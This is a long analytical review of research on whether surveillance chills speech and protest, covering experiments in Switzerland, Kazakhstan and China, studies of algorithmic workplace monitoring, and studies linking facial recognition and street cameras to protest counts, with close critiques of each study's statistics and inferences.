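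The dataveillance articles lowered comfort with sharing opinions by 0.17 points, with a margin of error from 0.13 to 0.21. This is equivalent to 17 people in 100 moving one step down the scale. The drop is about the same size as the gap between participants with and without a degree (0.18) and about half the gap between men and women (0.36).

The odds ratio was 0.87 for searching and 0.77 for disclosing. For someone with a 50% chance of doing either, these are drops of about 3.5 and 6.5 percentage points. The drop is smaller for people whose chance is closer to 0% or 100%. Someone who normally answers 95% of personal questions would answer about 93.6% after reading a dataveillance article.

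The researchers estimated that the effect on opinion sharing ranged from about −0.50 for some people to +0.17 for others. If the effects follow the bell curve that the model assumes, about one person in six became more comfortable after reading about dataveillance. Festic and colleagues call this a "warming effect", describe it as rare, and suggest that reactance might explain it. They found no clear sign that age, gender or education changed how strongly people reacted.

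### Did the effect build up?

If each reminder had a lasting effect, participants who happened to get more dataveillance articles should have ended up less comfortable overall. Festic and colleagues compared participants with each other and found that greater exposure was associated with less searching (p = 0.031), but not significantly with opinion sharing (p = 0.11) or disclosure (p = 0.39).

Comparing participants who received the dataveillance version more often with those who received it less often reveals little about whether its effects accumulated, because most received it at similar rates. With a 70% chance at each of 19 prompts, about two thirds of participants should have received it between 60% and 80% of the time. The estimate for opinion sharing compares someone who always received it with someone who never did, and almost nobody was close to either. The estimated fall is 0.42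 points, with a margin of error from a fall of 0.93 to a rise of 0.09. The fall should be about 0.17 points if the effects wore off before the next prompt and larger if they accumulated, and the data are consistent with both.

For searching, the same comparison gives a fall of 19 points, several times the immediate effect. But the margin of error runs from about 1 point to 37, so this is very uncertain evidence that the effect of reminders accumulates. A better test would randomly assign some people to receive only dataveillance articles for six weeks and others to receive none, but Festic and colleagues considered a separate control group unfeasible.

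### What stated comfort shows

People who feel less comfortable do not necessarily say less. A person may drop from 4 to 3 on the comfort scale and still post, or may never have posted about dating apps and so have nothing to withhold. The opinion measure is therefore evidence about attitudes, which the model of Büchi and colleagues places two steps before behaviour.

The other measures are closer to behaviour than stated comfort is, since participants had to search to paste a link and had to disclose something to answer the vaccination question. These measures moved in the same direction as stated comfort, which is reassuring. Participants could also have said they were uncomfortable just to avoid searching, but lazy people were equally likely to get either version of an article, so laziness can't explain the difference between the versions.

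But the participants disclosed these things to a university, which many of them trusted. Some of the 33 focus group participants said they hold back more in daily life than they did in the study, and nobody said the opposite. Festic and colleagues infer that their study probably underestimated the real effect. That is plausible, but the focus group participants were talking to the research team about their own results from a study of self-censorship, which may have prompted them to remember being cautious.

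### Why the sense of being watched barely moved

The dataveillance articles were supposed to work by making people feel watched. After each article, participants rated statements such as "My every move is watched online" from 1 to 5. The articles raised this rating by only 0.04 points, but lowered comfort with sharing opinions by 0.17. If they lowered comfort only by making people feel watched, each extra point of that feeling would have to lower comfort by about four points, the entire length of the scale.

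One reason is that people already felt watched. People's average rating of this feeling was 3.69 even after they read the ordinary articles, and differences between people accounted for 82% of the variation, so the feeling is mostly a settled opinion that one article does little to change. This doesn't explain why comfort changed more.

A likelier explanation is that the articles taught people something else. A reader of the period-tracking story already knows that apps collect data, but she learns that someone might use the data against women in a particular way. In the expected-cost formula, her estimate of being noticed stays the same while her estimates of the punishment and its cost rise. That change would not show up in her response to a general statement about every move being watched, but it would show up if she were asked whether she is comfortable discussing abortion online. The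 story may also have told her that other women were becoming careful, which would influence her through norms.

Another possibility is that the dataveillance versions were more unpleasant, and people are less keen to discuss unpleasant news. Festic and colleagues could test this with equally alarming articles that don't involve data collection. Without that test, their experiment is good evidence that news about dataveillance makes people warier of communicating about the same topic, but weaker evidence that feeling watched is the cause.

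Over the six weeks, participants felt somewhat more watched, yet their comfort with sharing opinions rose by about 0.23 points between the first prompt and the last. They may just have got used to the questions, although their comfort with disclosing personal information fell.

The researchers also dropped two of the 19 topics, cyber grooming and household electricity use, because the dataveillance articles on them had not made readers feel more watched. Selecting topics by their results can inflate an estimate, but with 17 topics left the increase was probably slight.

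### Refusing to answer in Kazakhstan

*Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa 2026) tested whether reminding people in Kazakhstan of surveillance makes them decline to answer political questions. The Swiss participants had little reason to fear their government, but people in Kazakhstan had more. In 2019, the state forced internet users to install a certificate that let it decrypt their traffic, and kept the system running for about three weeks. In January 2022, the authorities put down mass protests, with hundreds of deaths and thousands of arrests.

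In November 2023, 5,025 people recruited through social media by a Kazakh polling organisation took the survey. They were randomly assigned to read standard instructions, a warning that the government might be able to access their online activity, or an assurance that encryption would keep their answers confidential. They were then asked whether three things were justified: taking part in protests for political change, helping Russia avoid Western sanctions, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. For half of them, the last question used Russia's own name for the invasion, the "Special Military Operation". They could also choose "Prefer not to answer". As a check, the survey included a harmless question about working more than 50 hours a week, and the warning had no effect on responses to it.

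| Question | Refused, no message | Refusals after warning | "Justified" after warning | "Not justified" after warning | Refusals after privacy promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protests | 28.6% | +4.0 | −2.5 | −1.4 | +0.8 |
| Avoiding sanctions | 31.7% | +2.5 | −0.4 | −2.1 | −0.6 |
| Invasion of Ukraine | 31.6% | +3.2 | +0.9 | −4.2 | +0.7 |

*Changes are in percentage points compared with people who read no message.*

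Across the three questions, the warning raised refusals by 3.3 points, so the share of people who answered fell from about 69.4% to 66.1%. This is a relative fall of about 5% and an odds ratio of 0.86. The odds ratio is almost the same as the 0.87 for searching in Switzerland, even though the countries, messages and acts were quite different. With only two experiments to compare, the similarity may be a coincidence.

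The main results table in the published article gives the effect of the warning as 0.003, or 0.3 points, which is a misprint. The table marks the effect as statistically significant, but an effect that small could not be significant with the reported standard error of 0.9 points. The text gives 3.3 points, the raw changes in refusals average 3.2 points, and the table in an earlier manuscript, Karpa (2025), has 0.033.

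The standard error, which measures how far chance alone typically moves an estimate, is probably also too small. Its value of 0.9 points is about what 15,075 unrelated answers would give, but the table counts three answers from each person, and someone who refuses one political question is more likely to refuse the next. At the extreme, if everyone treated all three questions alike, the standard error would be about 1.6 points. The 3.3-point effect would still be about twice the standard error, which is roughly the usual threshold for significance.

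### Which questions, and which people?

Karpa concludes that the protest question mainly drove the result, because only that question had a rise in refusals that was clearly significant on its own. That would make sense, since it is the only question about domestic politics. But with about 1,700 people in each group, chance moves each estimate by around 1.6 points, so rises of 4.0, 3.2 and 2.5 points are not distinguishable from each other. The evidence is clearest for protest, but it doesn't establish that people became more cautious about protest than about the war.

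The share of people who called protest justified fell by 2.5 points from 32.3%, a relative drop of 8%, compared with a relative drop of 4% in the share who called it unjustified. The share who called the invasion unjustified fell by 4.2 points, while the share who called it justified rose by 0.9 points.

That rise could easily be due to chance. If it were real, some opponents of the war might have started claiming to support it. Eck, Hatz and colleagues (2021), in *Evade and Deceive?*, call this preference falsification and distinguish it from self-censorship and from opting out altogether. Item non-response counts people who openly decline to answer but not those who lie, so it can understate how much a warning distorts a survey.

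Only 25 people quit the survey after reading their message, seven of them in the group that read the warning, so the warning did not silence people by making them quit. However, the survey began with 28,201 participants, and most of those who left did so on the first pages. Anyone too nervous to take a political survey at all had probably left before Karpa assigned the messages.

About a third of respondents got some of their news from abroad. The warning raised refusals by 6.1 points among them and by 0.9 among everyone else. Karpa thinks this is because better-informed people know which subjects are dangerous. His summary, *Surveillance Silences the Informed*, attributes the entire effect to the respondents who got news from abroad.

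That is too confident, because the difference between the groups is estimated less precisely than the average, so the extra standard error from asking each person three questions matters more here. In the extreme case described above, the difference would no longer be significant. People with a university education, who should also be better informed, did not react significantly more than others (3.9 points compared with 2.2).

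Karpa also points out that people who follow only domestic media refuse to answer more often even without a warning, by about 14 points after adjusting for other characteristics. A warning may therefore silence few more of them. Most of them still answered, so refusals could have risen, but those who were easily frightened may already have been refusing.

The privacy promise changed refusals by only 0.3 points. Karpa suggests that people are loss averse about privacy, meaning that losing it affects them more than gaining it, and concludes that privacy technology is no remedy for surveillance. The experiment doesn't show this conclusion to be true, because participants read a sentence about encryption but had no tool to try out and learn to trust. Their government had recently decrypted its citizens' web traffic, so a reasonable person might not believe the sentence. Karpa himself notes that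 the privacy message may have been weaker than the warning.

### Reminders that did little

Other experiments weaken the case that reminders generally make people say less. *Is knowledge power?* (Stubenvoll and Binder, 2024) tested whether learning about online privacy puts people off using the internet. Among 500 Austrian students, mostly women, some learned facts about data collection and others learned practical ways to protect themselves. The researchers used browser histories to study the students' online behaviour, and none of the lessons changed it significantly. The students who learned facts even reported fewer chilling effects over time.

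This is the only one of these experiments that used records of ordinary browsing, so its null result deserves weight, but it conflicts with the Swiss finding less than it seems to. The Swiss effect on opinion sharing was about 0.13 standard deviations, where a standard deviation is the typical distance between an answer and the average. A single comparison of two groups of 250 people would detect an effect of that size only about one time in three. The treatments also differed, since a lesson tells people how data collection works and may leave them feeling more in control, while the Swiss articles described what could go wrong.

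The kind of monitoring and the country may matter too. In *Ethical side-effect of dataveillance in advertising* (2024), Strycharz and Segijn studied data collection by advertisers in the United States and the Netherlands, using a survey of 334 people and an experiment with 536. Whether people expected to change their media use depended on how the advertiser collected the data, and chilling effects were more common in the United States.

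European data protection law might explain the difference between the countries, since Dutch users have more legal control over their data. But the two countries differ in many other ways, and comparing them can't separate the effect of the law from that of, say, trust in companies. Still, the difference suggests that an effect measured in one setting may not hold in another. The effect may also depend on the type of watcher, which Xu (2023) tested by comparing digital with in-person surveillance in China.

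### What a reminder can't measure

People who get no reminder also live with surveillance, so these experiments measure only the effect that a reminder adds, which may be a small part of surveillance's total effect.

In Karpa's experiment, 30.6% of answers were refusals without a warning and 33.9% with one. Nobody knows what share of people would refuse if they did not feel watched at all, though some would because they have no opinion or find the question tedious. If that share were 28%, everyday surveillance would already account for 2.6 points of the refusals, and if it were 10%, for more than 20 points. The experiment would show the same 3.3-point increase in both cases.

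A reminder is also likely to have the least effect where surveillance is most familiar. Someone who already thinks there is an 80% chance that officials will see her answer has much less room to raise that estimate than someone who starts at 1%. A small effect can therefore mean either that people don't care about surveillance or that they stopped speaking freely long ago. Either could explain the 0.9-point effect among Kazakhs who follow only domestic news. Many respondents also had good reason to be careful even without a reminder, because the pollsters paid them through their phone numbers and Kazakh law ties each SIM card to an ID.

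Reminders can also overstate the effect, because the warning in the Kazakhstan experiment came just before the questions. If people forget such warnings quickly, constant monitoring with few reminders would silence fewer people than the experiment suggests. This error and the one above bias the estimate in opposite directions, and nobody has measured either well enough to say which is larger.

Measuring the whole effect would require removing the feeling of being watched, which the privacy promise tried to do. Karpa reads its failure as support for Büchi and colleagues' prediction that communication recovers only partly after a shock. But recovery happens over time, and he surveyed people once. Asking them afterwards whether they believed the promise would have helped. If those who believed it were no more likely to answer than the others, that would be some evidence that surveillance had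 suppressed little speech to begin with, although people who trust such promises may differ from people who don't.

A list experiment avoids the problem of trust because people don't have to reveal their own views. Researchers show them a list of statements and ask only how many they agree with. A random half also see a sensitive statement, such as "I support the government." The difference between the two groups' average counts is an estimate of the share who agree with the sensitive statement. If 80% say they support the government when asked directly but the list experiment gives an estimate of 60%, about 20 points of the stated support are probably insincere.

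Karpa describes his effect as modest compared with the one Robinson and Tannenberg found using list experiments in China in 2019, but the two studies measure different things. A list experiment picks up everything that makes people hide a view, including embarrassment in front of the interviewer and fear of what the neighbours might hear. It is therefore better than a reminder for estimating how much people conceal, but worse for estimating how much of that concealment is due to surveillance.

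## Does it matter whether a person or a machine is watching?

The experiments so far have mostly varied whether people thought about monitoring, and rarely who or what was doing it. States once needed a great many people to do the monitoring. At its peak the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had more than 90,000 employees and nearly 170,000 informers. By 2018 China had about 350 million surveillance cameras, or one for every four people.

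In *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences*, Xu argues that surveillance has grown so much partly because people resent machines less than informers. An informer is a friend, neighbour or classmate who passes on secrets for money or favours, and who may invent some to settle a quarrel. People who know there are informers around them trust each other less and think worse of the government that recruits them. A server that logs posts involves no betrayal, and people can't sense its presence. But it can still lead to punishment, so Xu expects people to hold back about as much as they would under informers.

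### A dispute about a dormitory

In March 2019, Xu tested this on 539 students at two universities, one in northern and one in western China. The students filled out a paper questionnaire because an online survey about online monitoring could have made them censor their answers.

All participants read the same story, in which their university is moving them from a new residence hall to one of its oldest dormitories without lowering the rent, and they are thinking of complaining to the Ministry of Education through its online mailbox. The more students complain, the better their chances, but if the university finds out who took part, it may interrogate them or put a demerit on their record.

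Each student then read one of three endings. In the first, the university has promised benefits to some students in the hall, who secretly report the names of those who complain. In the second, the university identifies students who complain by monitoring online activity through its own servers. In the control version, complaints are anonymous.

The main results come from 353 students who answered the same questions before and after reading the ending. The table gives the change in their answers, compared with the change in the control group.

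| Question (scale, average answer) | Informers | Digital monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in students in the same hall (0–10, 6.1) | −1.38 (p < 0.001) | −0.60 (p < 0.001) |
| Approval of the university (0–10, 5.2) | −1.39 (p < 0.001) | −0.33 (p = 0.12) |
| Share of the hall expected to complain (43.7%) | −18.0 points (p < 0.001) | −16.2 points (p < 0.001) |
| Own willingness to complain (1–4, 2.3) | −0.12 (p = 0.28) | −0.28 (p = 0.002) |
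| Willingness to criticise the policy online (1–4, 2.5) | −0.14 (p = 0.24) | −0.16 (p = 0.09) |
| Willingness to criticise it to other students (1–4, 3.2) | −0.18 (p = 0.24) | +0.04 (p = 0.71) |

The results support the claim about resentment. Informers lowered trust more than twice as much as digital monitoring did, and approval of the university about four times as much. Xu uses that approval as a stand-in for the regime's legitimacy, since most Chinese universities are state bodies.

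The claim that both kinds of surveillance deter people equally is less well supported. Digital monitoring lowered students' willingness to complain by an average of 0.28 steps on the scale, but the effect of informers could easily be due to chance. Xu also reports a second model in which the effect of informers is statistically significant, but calculates its margin of error by treating each university as a single unit, and two units are far too few for this to work. Xu attributes the weaker effect of informers to students being able to hide an online complaint from their hallmates but not from the university's server. If so, informers might deter people more from a street march, where hallmates can see who turns up.

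Control groups in the earlier experiments simply got no reminder, but Xu's control group read that nobody would know who complained. This comes closer to measuring the total effect of surveillance, but part of each gap comes from the reassurance. The regression coefficients imply that trust rose by about a third of a point in the control group and fell by only about a quarter of a point under digital monitoring, so more than half of the 0.60-point gap in trust comes from the control group. The same calculation isn't possible for willingness to complain, because the appendix mistakenly prints another question's results there.

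Xu argues that surveillance should deter everyone else even more than students, because students are the group most likely to protest. That seems wrong under the expected-cost formula, because surveillance can't deter a pensioner who would never have complained.

### Expecting others to stay away

The largest political effect in the table is on what students expected of each other. Xu used causal mediation analysis, which splits an effect into a part that runs through some intermediate step and a part that doesn't, to test whether this second-order belief explains why they became less willing to complain themselves. In the simplest case the indirect part is a product:

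**indirect effect = (effect of surveillance on the belief) × (effect of the belief on willingness)**

Xu found a significant indirect effect through expectations for both kinds of surveillance, and almost none through trust. As an illustration, suppose digital monitoring lowers a student's estimate of how many others will complain by 16 points, and each point lowers her own willingness by a hypothetical 0.01. The indirect effect is then 16 × 0.01 = 0.16, a bit more than half of the total fall of 0.28.

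The analysis assumes that no unmeasured factor confounds either step. Random assignment ensures this for the effect of surveillance on the belief, but Xu didn't randomise the belief itself. A timid student may be unwilling to complain and also assume that others are as timid as she is. Her belief and her willingness would then be correlated without one causing the other, and the 0.01 estimate would be too high. Xu controls for age, income, party membership, interest in politics and other characteristics, but not for timidity.

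The table also has a result that doesn't fit this explanation well. Informers lowered expectations slightly more than digital monitoring did, but lowered willingness less than half as much. If expectations were the main cause, the two effects on willingness should have been about equal, though the gap may be chance (p = 0.15). A cleaner test would be to tell randomly chosen students that many or few of their hallmates plan to complain, and see whether they change their own plans.

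### The Tianjin explosions

To see whether the results hold outside two universities, Xu used survey data collected around the time of the explosions at a chemical warehouse in the port of Tianjin, which killed 173 people on August 12, 2015. Censorship on Weibo, a Chinese social network, rose tenfold as officials tried to contain the discussion. Interviewers for the Chinese General Social Survey spoke to 10,968 people that year, some just before the explosions and some just after.

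Xu compared only internet users interviewed within two weeks of the explosions, and only about 470 of them answered the questions on political rights. On a scale from 1 to 5, those interviewed after the explosions agreed less that the law protects public criticism of the government (−0.72) and that officials don't obstruct petitions (−0.75). Trust in other people didn't change detectably, which fits the experiment.

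But approval of the government's reforms, which Xu uses to measure legitimacy, also fell by 0.72. Xu attributes this decline to anger about the disaster and the other two declines to surveillance, although all three are nearly the same size and followed the same event. Someone who has just read that corruption may have caused 173 deaths could well conclude that the law doesn't protect critics, even if no censor has deleted anything.

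Xu tries to separate the two causes by comparing provinces. Confidence in petitions fell more in provinces where more counties had piloted police camera networks. Confidence in free speech also fell more there, but the difference isn't statistically significant. Street cameras are also an indirect measure of online monitoring, since a province can have many cameras and few censors.

The estimates also depend heavily on the method. When Xu used a method that gives more weight to interviews close to the explosions, the drop for petitions shrank to 0.10 and was no longer distinguishable from zero, and the drop for free speech halved. With a one-week window, the estimate for free speech turned positive. The Tianjin data are therefore weak evidence that surveillance lowers people's confidence in their rights, and they don't measure whether anyone said less.

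### Judged by an algorithm

Experiments in the United States suggest the opposite about resentment. In one, reported in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024), 157 students brainstormed ideas for a theme park in groups on Zoom. Some believed that artificial intelligence (AI) was monitoring them, while others believed a research assistant was. After three minutes, every group heard that it wasn't coming up with enough ideas, regardless of what it had produced. The AI was a Zoom account that the researchers had named "AI Technology Feed".

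When the students could comment on the study afterwards, 31% of those watched by the supposed AI criticised the monitoring, compared with 7% of those watched by the assistant. The AI group also came up with 27% fewer ideas when they went on to work alone. In a repeat with 117 people, both watchers sent the same written message and stayed in the room equally long. Seven of 60 people criticised the AI and none of 57 criticised the assistant. Those watched by the AI had 20% fewer ideas and felt less autonomous.

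Schlund and Zitek think people expect an algorithm to ignore context, so they feel they have to limit their behaviour to avoid being misread. That may explain the complaints, but in the repeat experiment the loss of autonomy didn't explain why people came up with fewer ideas, which could be due to distraction. Politeness may also have played a part, since criticising a research assistant is more awkward than criticising software. None of the experiments included an unmonitored group, so they can't show whether either watcher silenced anyone. Nobody appears to have published a direct replication.

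The effect also depended on the purpose of the monitoring. Schlund and Zitek asked 814 people to imagine working in a call centre where a person or an algorithm analysed their calls. People felt less autonomous under the algorithm than under a person when the aim was to evaluate them (2.49 against 2.85 on a scale from 1 to 7), but not when the aim was to give them feedback for their own development.

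*Humans judge, algorithms nudge* (Raveendhran and Fast, 2021) found the opposite in five experiments on workplace tracking, although Schlund and Zitek based their autonomy questions on that paper's. People accepted tracking more readily when only technology was involved, because they worried less about being judged negatively. Schlund and Zitek suggest that those experiments were closer to feedback than to evaluation. That can't fully explain the difference, because the preference for technology remained when the stated purpose of the tracking varied. Another difference is that Raveendhran and Fast asked people whether they would accept tracking, while the theme park students had just been tracked and undeservedly reprimanded.

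Both worries could apply to political speech. People may prefer that only a machine reads something embarrassing they wrote, but may want a human to read something sarcastic, because a machine might miss the sarcasm. Xu's students had little reason for the second worry, because a server can record who sent a complaint without interpreting it.

### Cameras, phones and motives

How much people mind digital surveillance also depends on the kind. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, surveyed 2,133 Chinese internet users, mostly under 40, in spring 2023. Respondents rated their support for four measures from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support). Average support was about 3.35 for cameras in public places, 3.30 for cameras in residential areas, 2.7 for tracking the location of phones, and 2.2 for analysing what people do on their phones, including their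 chats.

All respondents first read that surveillance helps against crime and epidemics. Some then read that the state uses surveillance to collect data on citizens' daily lives, some read that the state uses it to suppress dissent, and some read both messages. The message about dissent described local authorities using pandemic health codes, which controlled people's movements, to stop people from withdrawing money from their banks. Reading both messages lowered support for public cameras by 0.13 points and for phone tracking by 0.32. The message about dissent usually had a somewhat larger effect than the one about data collection.

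Chen and Zhan call the point where people turn from support to opposition a resistance threshold. In their data, how close people came to it depended much more on the technology than on the state's motive. Support for public cameras and for phone analysis differed by more than a full point, while learning about the state's motives never moved average support by more than about a third of a point. Even after both messages, support for phone tracking stayed at about 2.6, slightly above the middle of the scale. The gap between technologies may be somewhat exaggerated, since people who rate four measures side by side tend to compare them. The study also measured resistance only through survey answers and did not observe what people did.

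In *Knowing Is Disturbing*, Guo and Kostka studied feelings by asking 4,507 people in China to imagine being an invented character, Xiao Zhang. In one version, Xiao Zhang discovers that the authorities are recording his or her payments, travel and chats. In another, a friend mentions that cameras capture everyone in public places. Other versions involved censorship instead of surveillance, or both.

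Surveillance aimed at Xiao Zhang personally lowered positive emotions almost twice as much as surveillance of everyone did (0.52 against 0.28 on the study's index). It also raised negative emotions, mainly helplessness, disgust and anger, while surveillance of everyone did not detectably raise them. Fear was not among the strongest reactions, so there is reason to be cautious about treating these feelings as evidence of a chilling effect.

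Guo and Kostka found a similar contrast in interviews in ten Chinese cities. One interviewee saw "no difference between being watched by cameras and by other people", while another felt disgust at monitoring of private conversations on the messaging app WeChat.

Respondents' views of surveillance also worsened, but the change was less than half as large on questions about real government policies as on questions about Xiao Zhang's situation. Guo and Kostka suggest that people may have hidden their real opinions or found ways to justify their government's actions. A simpler possibility is that people learn little about their own lives from a story about an invented person.

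### What makes people resent a watcher, and what makes them go quiet

A government's approval and people's willingness to speak don't always fall together. Intrusiveness and known intent clearly affect approval, and intrusiveness seems to matter more. Their effect on speech is less certain, because neither Chen and Zhan nor Guo and Kostka measured whether people who disliked phone monitoring would also post less.

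Visibility decides whether people react at all. A student who has never heard of the university's monitoring complains as freely as before, so a government that hides its monitoring learns more about its critics but deters fewer of them. If it advertises the monitoring, it deters more people but probably loses some support, especially once people learn that it uses the data against critics. Xu theorizes that people mind machines less because they can't sense them. The experiment didn't test this, since the informers in the story were as hidden as the server. But only the informer version involved betrayal by fellow students, which is probably why trust fell so much more in that version.

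The watcher's ability to identify people has the best evidence of an effect on speech itself. Xu's students were less willing to complain when a server could reveal their names than when nobody could. Stoycheff's comparison of cookies with content moderation also supports this. In the expected-cost formula, the expected cost is zero if the watcher can't tell who acted, however intrusive or hostile the watcher is. Facial recognition matters because it lets cameras that used to only record a crowd identify the people in it.

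## Does surveillance keep people from protesting?

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tests whether facial recognition reduces unrest in China. It uses about 28,000 contracts that Chinese police and other security agencies signed with facial-recognition companies between 2013 and 2019, and matches them to events in 344 prefectures, the level of government between a province and a county. In one contract, from August 2018, police in the northeastern province of Heilongjiang ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

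The counts of unrest come from GDELT, a database that software compiles from news articles around the world. Only about a quarter of the events counted are protests. The rest are demands, such as a call for policy change, and threats, such as a threat to boycott.

### Police buy the technology where people protest

Simply comparing protest in heavily and lightly watched prefectures would be misleading, because police bought more surveillance technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, its police bought 0.20 standard deviations more facial recognition the next quarter, and more high-resolution cameras. Unrest also tends to continue from one quarter to the next, which could hide any effect of the technology.

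Beraja and colleagues used weather in their test because it affects unrest but police can't influence it. Weather changes how easily people can gather and how easily police can respond, and extreme weather can cause hardship that people blame on officials. If facial recognition suppresses unrest, weather that usually brings unrest should bring less of it where police had already bought a lot of the technology.

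They took 18 daily measurements, such as rainfall, thunder and wind speed, from the nearest weather station. They then used a LASSO regression, a method that discards weak predictors, to pick the combinations that best predicted unrest. They call the resulting forecast for each prefecture and quarter "conducive weather". The name is slightly misleading, because weather alone predicts local unrest poorly, and two of the three strongest predictors combine local weather with whether unrest occurred elsewhere in China that day.

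The main equation is:

**unrest = β₁ × AI + β₂ × weather + β₃ × (weather × AI) + prefecture effect + quarter effect + controls + error**

*AI* is the stock of facial-recognition contracts that the local police had signed by the previous quarter, and *weather* is the forecast. The prefecture and quarter effects correspond to the country and week effects in Marthews and Tucker's search model. Beraja and colleagues rescaled unrest, AI and weather to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. β₂ is therefore the effect of conducive weather on unrest where police have an average stock of AI, and β₃ is how much that effect changes with each additional standard deviation of AI. If the technology suppresses unrest, β₃ should be negative.

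### How large is the effect?

| What the prefecture has more of | Weather effect at the average stock (β₂) | Change per extra standard deviation (β₃) | Standard error of β₃ | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police AI | 0.92 | −0.23 | 0.12 | −25% |
| Police AI, with all controls | 0.95 | −0.27 | 0.13 | −28% |
| Police AI combined with cameras | 0.91 | −0.57 | 0.23 | −62% |
| AI bought by other public bodies | 0.94 | −0.04 | 0.03 | −5% |
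| Unrest in the previous quarter | 0.98 | −0.01 | 0.02 | −1% |

*All rows except the second control only for local economic output.*

A one-standard-deviation increase in police purchases of AI reduces the effect of favorable weather on unrest by about a quarter, from 0.92 to 0.69. The reduction is more than half where police also bought cameras. Cameras without AI did not suppress unrest.

The estimate for police AI alone is statistically significant at the usual 5% level when the equation controls for population, but falls just short when it controls only for economic output or government revenue. The estimates hardly differ, so the choice of controls isn't a serious problem. The wide margin of error, which runs from no reduction to a cut of about half, is a bigger problem.

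AI cuts the weather effect by a quarter, but its estimated effect on unrest overall is much smaller. Because the weather variable averages zero, the average effect of AI across all prefectures and quarters is β₁, or −0.008 standard deviations. That is about 0.15 fewer events per quarter, a fall of 6% from the average of 2.4 events per prefecture. With all the controls, the fall shrinks to 1.5% and is indistinguishable from zero.

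β₁ probably understates the effect, because police buy AI where they have trouble, which is why Beraja and colleagues turned to the weather. But the standard deviation of unrest is 18.5 events, nearly eight times the average, so a few prefectures with very high counts probably dominate the results. The estimate of a quarter mostly describes how much AI dampened surges in unrest, and it says little about an ordinary quarter in an ordinary prefecture. These conversions are also rough, since the averages in the article's summary table imply about twice as many events as the 9,267 given in its text.

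In the regression that combines AI with cameras, β₁ is 0.25, so a prefecture had more unrest in average conditions as it accumulated both technologies. It had less unrest only when the forecast was at least 0.43 standard deviations above average. The most likely reason for the increase is again that police buy these technologies where unrest is growing.

### Other explanations

The equation assumes that, without AI, the link between weather and unrest would have stayed the same over the years. Police purchases of AI grew steadily, so if weather that favors unrest led to less of it in 2019 than in 2014 for some other reason, such as tougher policing in general, the estimated effect of AI would include that change.

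Purchases by public bodies outside the police, such as hospitals, schools and state banks, also grew steadily. If a general trend, or a local government that was more competent or keener on technology, explained the result for police purchases, these purchases should show a similar result. They reduced the weather effect by only about 5%, which could easily be chance. That supports the researchers' interpretation, but the comparison is imprecise. The two coefficients differ by 0.18, and if the estimates are independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eight.

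Bias from relying on news reports is harder to check. Suppose the same weather sets off 100 protests in each of two prefectures, but reporters cover ten in one and only seven or eight in the other, where police have more AI and sources are more afraid to talk. The weather effect would look about a quarter smaller in the second prefecture, even though both had the same number of protests.

Beraja and colleagues respond that Chinese censors generally don't target news of local unrest, that the study's counts are close to those from Radio Free Asia, and that the results are similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in sensitivity. This makes official censorship an unlikely explanation, but it does less to rule out caution among the people who talk to reporters. That caution would also be a chilling effect, though on talking to the press rather than on protesting.

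### Fewer protests with and without fear

Even if facial recognition reduces unrest, it may not do so by scaring people into staying home. Beraja and colleagues write that the technology could help to identify protesters, crack down on them or deter them, but they can't separate these effects with their data.

Examining where protests disappear is one way to separate deterrence from preemption. For *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a 2026 conference paper, researchers used computer vision to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view images from 577,637 locations in China. They linked the cameras to 136,330 protests and to each city's purchases of facial recognition. The idea is that cameras should have a local effect because people can see and avoid them, while the effect of facial recognition should not depend on the street because police can use it to find organizers anywhere in the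 city.

In the most intensely monitored spots, cameras were associated with fewer protests, but only within 200 metres. Some protests appeared to have moved 200 to 400 metres away, and beyond that cameras made no difference. Cities with more cameras did not reliably have fewer protests overall, but cities with more facial recognition did, especially where cameras were densest. The researchers conclude that cameras mainly discipline people in the places they monitor, while facial recognition mainly lets the authorities stop protests before they grow.

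The evidence for displacement is only suggestive, partly because the ring between 200 and 400 metres covers three times the area of the circle inside it, so any protests that moved there are spread more thinly and harder to detect. Moving a protest around the corner is a much milder effect than preventing it, although the move may matter to protesters who wanted to stand in front of a particular government office.

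The camera study's finding that cameras have little effect alone and more when combined with facial recognition agrees with *AI-tocracy*. The two studies count protests differently, which makes their agreement more informative. The number of protests in the camera study matches the CASM-China dataset, for which Zhang and Pan used deep learning to find protests in social media posts from 2010 to mid-2017. They found that online censorship did not substantially limit the count. Compared with other datasets, theirs has more rural protests about land and few about ethnic or religious matters, so the camera study's results apply mainly to everyday grievances.

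The paper's evidence that facial recognition works through preemption is weaker than its title suggests. People who know that police can identify them from any camera in the city have a reason to avoid every protest, even those away from cameras. Xu's students became less willing to complain when a server could reveal their names, and they expected fewer others to join them. A city-wide fall in protests is therefore consistent with deterrence as well as preemption. Records of detentions and police visits would help to distinguish the two, because under preemption these should rise before protests fall.

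### The people who knock on doors

Better evidence for preemption comes from surveillance that residents hardly notice. Chinese cities employ grid workers, who each watch over a set of households and mediate local conflicts. Han Zhang, a Brown University sociologist who co-created CASM-China, studied what happened when cities began to monitor the workers themselves, for example by tracking their phones and making them upload live photos from their patrols.

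Using 51,611 procurement contracts, Zhang found that cities that used software to track their grid workers had significantly fewer protests, according to the Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026). Residents have no direct reason to fear software that checks whether a grid worker has finished his round, so the difference probably came from what the workers did. But more diligent workers may also be more visible, which could deter people from protesting, and cities that track their staff may differ from others in many ways.

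The workers' job is partly coercive and partly helpful. In *Under Watchful Eyes* (Guo 2024), neighbourhood agents in China describe a monthly evaluation with ten penalty points. They lose one point for failing to regularly visit people the state considers a threat to stability, and two to five for failing to settle complaints and prevent collective action. Guo found that both agents and cameras were associated with fewer protests, which conflicts with the two studies above on cameras. But only agents made complaints less likely to escalate into unrest, by promising to deal with the problem or warning people of the consequences.

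An official can prevent a protest by fixing broken heating or by threatening the organizer, and protest counts look the same either way. Fixing the heating is neither a chilling effect nor preemption in the usual sense. Some of the fall in protests in these studies may therefore be due to problems being solved, and nobody has estimated how much.

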